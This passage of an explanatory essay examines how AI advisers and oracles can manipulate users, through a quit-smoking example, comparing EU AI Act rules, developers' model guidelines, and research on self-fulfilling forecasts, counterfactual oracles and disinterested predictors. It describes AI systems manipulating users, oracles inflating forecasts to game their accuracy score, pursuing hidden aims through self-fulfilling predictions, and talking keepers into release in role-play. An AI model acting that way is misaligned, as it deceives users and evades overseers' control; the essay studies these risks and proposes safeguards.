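The words "or the effect" matter for Ana's app because they cover distortion that nobody intended. The word "purposefully", however, seems to require intent. Before the EU adopted the Act, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed interpreting that word in light of a system's incentives and planning, which would exclude accidents without requiring a humanlike mind. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also account for systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, for instance by exploiting how people rate the systems' answers.

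Whether Article 5 prohibits a manipulative technique depends largely on harm. The Commission's guidelines discuss a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to live more healthily and quit smoking. The Commission considers this unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. The chatbot still steers people without their awareness. Akbulut and colleagues prefer to count the manipulation itself as a harm, partly because a developer can measure a model's tactics before release, when nobody has yet suffered any consequences.

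Recital 29 of the EU AI Act says the ban on manipulation should not affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, and this one gives the patient's explicit consent as an example of meeting the requirements. The exemption would protect a clinic that uses an AI system to push a patient through painful exercises. It less clearly covers an ordinary coaching app, which may not be providing medical treatment. Consent still matters indirectly for such an app, because blunt messages hardly impair a user's ability to make an informed decision if the user asked for them and knows their purpose.

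### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write their own rules. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It lists psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis among the ways of doing so. The main test is whose goal the model is serving. A model that reminds Ana why she wants to stop smoking is serving her goal. Concealment is a sign that something is wrong.

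Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It allows Claude to influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. This is close to Noggle's view that a manipulator induces mistakes. Anthropic also considers it a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable telling the person about the influence, or expects that they would be upset to learn of it. Consent changes what is acceptable, since a user can ask for harsh, undiplomatic feedback.

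These rules give different results when an AI coach replaces Ben. In version B, suppose the app secretly writes to Ana's friends and gets them to shame her.

| Version | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pushes hard by agreed methods | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| B: secretly gets her friends to shame her | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Probably forbidden, for the concealment | Forbidden |
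| C: openly nags her to leave her job | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, out of respect for her choices |
| D: takes an undisclosed commission | Probably allowed, as the harm is small | Probably forbidden if it affects the advice | Probably forbidden, as she would be upset to learn of it |

A rule about agendas is hard to apply to version B, because the app is pursuing Ana's own goal. OpenAI's honesty rules address it more directly. In version D, EU consumer law on misleading sales practices is more likely to help Ana than the AI Act is.

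The companies' documents are stricter than Article 5 but have much less force. They describe how a model should behave, but training may teach it something else. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model that Anthropic uses to rate answers during training and had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not make this behaviour much more or less common.

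The discouraging replies in Ana's app would break both companies' rules, but Ana and the company might never find out. None of the replies would have to contain a lie, because people who quit smoking often relapse. To notice the problem, the company would have to compare replies from before and after training, or ask users every few months whether they feel more able to manage on their own.

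## Oracle systems: answers that influence the person who asks

The company behind Ana's app could try to stop it from discouraging her by making it wait for her questions and answer them truthfully, instead of sending her messages every day. Researchers call an AI system that only answers questions an oracle. An oracle seems safer than a coach because it can't write to Ana's friends or nag her about her job.

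But an oracle can still affect the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They mainly worry about a future system clever enough to talk its keepers into releasing it, and they mention informal role-playing experiments in which the person playing the oracle did this surprisingly often. Ana's oracle could influence her in more ordinary ways.

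### Choosing among true answers

Suppose Ana asks an oracle what will happen if she stops smoking. Her risk of heart disease will fall. She will probably be irritable and sleep badly for a while. Most people who try to quit start smoking again. All of this is true, but a short answer can't include everything. An oracle trained to get people to quit would probably start with heart disease, while one trained to bring users back the next day might start with relapse.

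An oracle can choose which true statements to make, as a surgeon does when he says "90% survive" rather than "10% die", but it has thousands of facts to choose from and can arrange them in any order. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard news aggregators as weak manipulative oracles that already exist, because the aggregators pick stories that reinforce what the reader thinks.

A narrow question limits this kind of steering. An oracle has far less choice in how to answer "What are the most common withdrawal symptoms?" than "What should I know about stopping?" Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a stricter limit, the "low-bandwidth" oracle, which must pick its answer from a short list that people have checked beforehand. In the extreme case, it can say only yes or no.

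Even one word can steer someone. If Ana asks "Will I manage to stop?", a "yes" may give her the confidence to stop. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

### Foreseeing an effect and choosing an answer for it

An oracle that knew Ana well could predict how she would react to each possible answer. Some people conclude that it couldn't help manipulating her, because it would know what she would do after any answer it gave, and so would in effect decide what she did. On this view, even showing her a chart instead of a paragraph would be manipulation if the system knew the chart would affect her differently.

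This argument wrongly equates foreseeing an effect with choosing an answer to produce it. A doctor who tells a patient that he has cancer may know that he will cancel his holiday, but she isn't manipulating him into cancelling it, because she would have told him the same thing if she had expected him to go anyway. A possible test for manipulation is therefore whether the adviser would have given a different answer if she had predicted a different reaction.

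In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a design for AI systems on the same distinction. They argue that a system can forecast the effects of its answers without choosing answers in order to cause them.

The test is hardest to apply when two answers are equally true and relevant, and the oracle can predict that one will lead Ana to quit and the other to carry on. It can't avoid knowing this, but it can follow a rule that ignores it, such as giving her both answers or picking one at random. A random choice still affects her, but it doesn't favor either outcome.

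Ana might want the oracle to consider the effects of its answers. If she says "Remind me why I'm doing this", she is asking for an answer chosen to keep her off cigarettes, and the oracle doesn't manipulate her by giving one. Choosing an answer for that effect could be manipulative if she were still deciding and had asked for information. An adviser that can predict how someone will respond can still avoid manipulating them, but it can't call an effect it foresaw an accident.

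### Forecasts that change what they predict

The distinction between foreseeing and choosing is harder to apply when the right answer depends on which answer the oracle gives.

#### Example – Ana asks for her chances

Ana asks the oracle how likely she is to stop smoking this year. A high figure encourages her and a low one discourages her. If the oracle gives the probability p, her actual probability of stopping, q, becomes

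q = 0.3 + 0.5p.

If it says 0, she has a 30% chance. If it says 1, she has an 80% chance.

The forecast is accurate only if p equals q. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6, so 60% is the only accurate forecast.

Now suppose the developers score the oracle by its squared error, a common measure of accuracy. If Ana stops, the error is (1 − p)², and if she doesn't, it is p². The expected error is therefore

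q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p².

Replacing q with 0.3 + 0.5p gives

0.3 + 0.5p − 0.6p − p² + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The oracle's error shrinks as its forecast rises, so the error is smallest when it tells Ana that she is certain to stop. The table shows why by dividing the expected error into two parts.

| Forecast (p) | Ana's actual chance (q) | Error from misjudging her chance, (q − p)² | Error from her being hard to predict, q(1 − q) | Total |
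|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

An answer of 0.6 matches Ana's chance exactly, but what she will do is still hard to predict. An answer of 1 overstates her chance by 20 percentage points but makes her more predictable. The oracle scores better with the second answer because the gain from predictability is larger than the penalty for the overstatement.

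Ana appears to benefit, because her chance of stopping is 80% instead of 60%. But suppose she were more discouraged to begin with, so that q = 0.1 + 0.5p. The accurate forecast would then be 20%, and the expected error would be 0.1 + 0.3p. Under the same scoring rule, the oracle would now do best by telling her she had no chance at all, which would cut her actual chance from 20% to 10%.

#### How general the problem is

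Ana's numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this guarantee fails for forecasts that influence their own outcomes. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never one that comes true.

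They also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated kinds of influence. The best-scoring forecasts were wrong by 0.10 on average, measured as a distance across all five probabilities. These are toy models, so the figure is weak evidence of how inaccurate a real oracle would be.

A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs simple rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in his model, which includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as we like, but only by penalizing some errors enormously more than others. A system trained on such a rule might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. No proper scoring rule can guarantee this accuracy for questions with three or more outcomes, which would include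 Ana's if she counted cutting down as a separate result.

#### When several forecasts would come true

Accuracy doesn't always determine what an oracle should say. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Because readers react to the forecast, publishing 10%, 60% or 90% would each prove accurate, but the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

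A system scored on squared error would do something even worse than picking the wrong one of these. Under the formula in the example, its expected error is lowest when it announces that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability about 95%.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that when any of several forecasts would come true if given, even a purely predictive system can in effect choose among them. If it had a hidden aim, it could pursue that aim without ever giving an inaccurate forecast.

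One way to remove this freedom is to train the system in steps. At each step, it treats the outcome of its last forecast as fixed and moves its next forecast to match. If the oracle first tells people like Ana that they are certain to stop, 80% do. It then forecasts 80%, 70% stop, and its forecasts gradually approach 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues favour methods of this kind because they lead to honest forecasts without rewarding the system for its choice of outcome. In the bank example, however, the result would depend on the starting point. A first forecast just below 60% would lead to 10%, and one just above it would lead to 90%.

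### Could Ana consent to an inflated forecast?

Ana might be glad to hear "100%" if it raises her chance of stopping by 20 points. She could authorise this kind of deception in advance by telling the oracle to give her whatever figure would help her most.

Her permission might spoil the effect. The formula applies to someone who believes the forecast, and Ana has less reason to believe a figure she knows the oracle may have inflated. Defaults seem to work about as well after disclosure, but they don't depend on belief the way a forecast does.

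The false figure could also affect her other decisions. If she thinks she is certain to stop, she may see no risk in handing Ben €500 under the deposit contract, though she has a one in five chance of losing it. She would need to limit her permission to encouragement and have a way to ask for the real figure when money depends on it.

Even a well-drafted permission wouldn't cover the oracle in the example. Ana would be agreeing to figures chosen to help her quit, but this oracle would give her whichever figures improved its score. She would find this out only if she became discouraged and it predicted that she would fail. To stay within her consent, the company would have to train the system to help her quit.

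It is simpler to keep the forecast and the encouragement separate. The oracle can say that her chance is 60% and that people who expect to succeed tend to do better. Ben can then encourage her as much as he likes, and she will know whether she is hearing a forecast or encouragement.

### Scoring the oracle when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main proposal is to reward an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the system gives its answer, receives no reward and shuts down before anyone sees what it said. Occasionally, at random, an automatic process hides the answer, waits to see what happens and scores the oracle on its accuracy. If E is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, the reward is

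R = E × S,

where S is the accuracy score. An answer that persuades somebody earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads it. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden, so they call it a "counterfactual oracle".

This removes the reward for steering Ana, but reading the answer can still influence her and make the answer wrong. Suppose she would have a 45% chance of stopping if she heard no forecast. The counterfactual oracle tells her 45%, and by the formula, her chance then rises to 52.5%.

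Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company might earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction, but 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6, because published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

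This weakness can be an advantage when the oracle gives warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that help keep the predicted harm from happening. If the oracle tells Ana that she will probably smoke at her cousin's wedding, and she avoids smoking by asking a friend to stay with her, the forecast has helped her even though it turned out to be wrong.

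The method also needs questions whose answers can be checked automatically when the oracle's answer is hidden and so can't affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if doctors still try the treatment when its answer is hidden. People must also not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

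Later proposals treat the answer as hidden without actually hiding it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design that hides the answer only in the system's model of the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for a forecast on the assumption that someone immediately deletes it, and having a second copy of the system judge whether releasing the forecast would be harmful. They add that if the assumption contradicts the system's training data, any probability may count as correct, and a hidden aim could then affect the answer.

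### Forecasts with conditions attached

An oracle can also give Ana a separate forecast for each thing she might do, such as a 60% chance of stopping if she uses nicotine patches and a 5% chance if she doesn't. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that such forecasts can stay accurate even though people respond to them, but only if the conditions cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. The method works if hearing "60%" changes only whether Ana uses patches, but not if it also makes her more determined to stop.

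Even when the conditions cover everything, ordinary scoring gives the oracle a reason to mislead her. If it forecasts honestly, she uses the patches and the expected squared error is 0.24. If it falsely says that patches would give her a 1% chance of quitting, she doesn't use them, so nobody discovers the lie. She will then almost certainly go on smoking, so its 5% forecast has an expected error of only about 0.05.

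Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The first ties the oracle's score to how well things turn out for the person deciding and adds a reward for accuracy. This rewards the oracle when Ana succeeds, which suits her only if the developers have correctly identified what she wants. The second penalizes the oracle only for misjudging the probability, not for people being hard to predict. In Ana's first example, this counts only the third column of the table, where the accurate forecast of 60% has no error. A company can't calculate that score from Ana alone, because she either stops or doesn't, but could estimate it from many similar users who heard the same forecast.

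### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Besides changing the score, developers can keep the effects of answers out of training altogether, as in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues. Their "disinterested" predictor learns from a fixed collection of data, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people read its answers. Training therefore wouldn't reward it for making Ana more predictable or for pleasing her.

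The training data also separates facts from claims. If someone writes on a website that smoking calms the nerves, the data records this as a claim, not as a fact. Bengio and colleagues intend this to make the predictor explain what people say instead of imitating them. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the risk that releasing it would cause harm, and withholds it if that risk is too high.

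Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Roughly, serious harm would require many wrong answers that all pointed the same way, and nothing in the training favours such a pattern. The proof covers hidden goals but not ordinary mistakes or misuse. They also set out what separating facts from claims has to achieve but don't provide a finished method for doing it, so a company couldn't yet install the design in Ana's app.

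An honest predictor could also make manipulation easier for the software around it. Suppose the app used the predictor to estimate, for each of a hundred possible messages, how likely Ana was to come back the next day, and then sent her the message with the highest figure. Every estimate would be truthful, but the app would still have manipulated her. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't rule out building the predictor into a system that pursues goals. They propose putting any goal-seeking into separate code that people can inspect. In the app, an inspector would find the instruction to choose the message most likely to bring Ana back.

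### Comparing answers that looked equally good beforehand

Even if nobody can inspect the system's goals, people may be able to notice that an answer has had a strange effect. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, discusses this in an appendix on subtle manipulation. Its approach resembles the proposal, outlined by a commenter on Byrnes's post, to consult all of a person's possible future selves.

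In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. Looking back, he sees nothing wrong with how he reached this view. But beforehand, he would have been equally happy to watch any of many other advertisements, and almost all of them would have left him thinking that a life of making paperclips was a bad idea. The method detects the manipulation by comparing these possible outcomes, so nobody has to understand how the advertisement worked.

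We can make the same comparison for Ana. Suppose the oracle has twenty accurate answers to her question about stopping, and she would be equally content with any of them. If nineteen would leave her wanting to keep her job and the oracle gives her the one that makes her resign, that is a reason for suspicion.

An unusual result isn't always bad, however. In the report's hypothetical example, most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, and ordinary air is the exception. Averaging over the possibilities would then favour madness, so the report suggests giving extra weight to the conditions people are used to. Explanations raise a similar problem. If nineteen answers are muddled and one finally makes Ana understand that her job is damaging her health, she needed the unusual answer.

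The method also requires a system to work out what would have happened if it had given different answers, and how other people might be influencing the person asking. The report presents the method as a best guess that needs much more work.

### The adviser who doesn't mind what Ana concludes

A more direct safeguard would be an adviser that gives Ana relevant information but is indifferent to what she ends up wanting. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes sees a lot of merit in this idea because it fits the ordinary intuition that advice leaves the decision to the other person.

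He rejects it because what he most wants from advanced AI systems is help in understanding important and unfamiliar ideas. He doesn't think an adviser can successfully explain a difficult new idea without caring whether the other person understands it. He would like a system that behaves like a "disagreeable nerd", noticing where people are confused and looking for better ways to correct them. Such a system chooses its words for their effect on people's beliefs. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, it also chooses them for their effect on what people want.

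One reply is that an adviser can try to help someone understand without aiming for a particular conclusion. A philosophy teacher may try five explanations of an argument before a student grasps it, and still give her top marks for an essay that rejects it. Similarly, the oracle could keep explaining the evidence on nicotine patches until Ana can say how much they help, what the side effects are and how sure researchers are about both. It could then stop, whether or not she decides to use them.

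This reply works only if the oracle can check Ana's understanding separately from her decision. If it treats her refusal to use patches as proof that she hasn't understood, it will keep explaining until she gives in, much like Noggle's persistent arguer, who keeps offering reasons to someone who has made clear that they are unwelcome. A better check would use questions that Ana could answer correctly whatever she had decided, and she should be able to end the lesson.

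Byrnes could fairly answer that a system that predicts people well will often be able to predict, before explaining anything, how understanding will change what someone wants. The distinction between foreseeing and choosing helps here too. If the oracle would explain the evidence to a smoker just as carefully even if it predicted that she would keep smoking, it isn't using the explanation to get her to quit.

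The oracle would still have to decide what is worth understanding. It could teach Ana everything about the benefits of patches, test her fairly and never mention that some people stop without them. She can reduce this risk by choosing the topics herself and asking what the oracle has left out, though she may not know enough to tell whether its answer is complete. The company could also have a separately trained system look for omissions. Neither precaution provides the exact definition that Byrnes wants, but both make it harder for an oracle to lead Ana to a conclusion by teaching her only the facts that support it.
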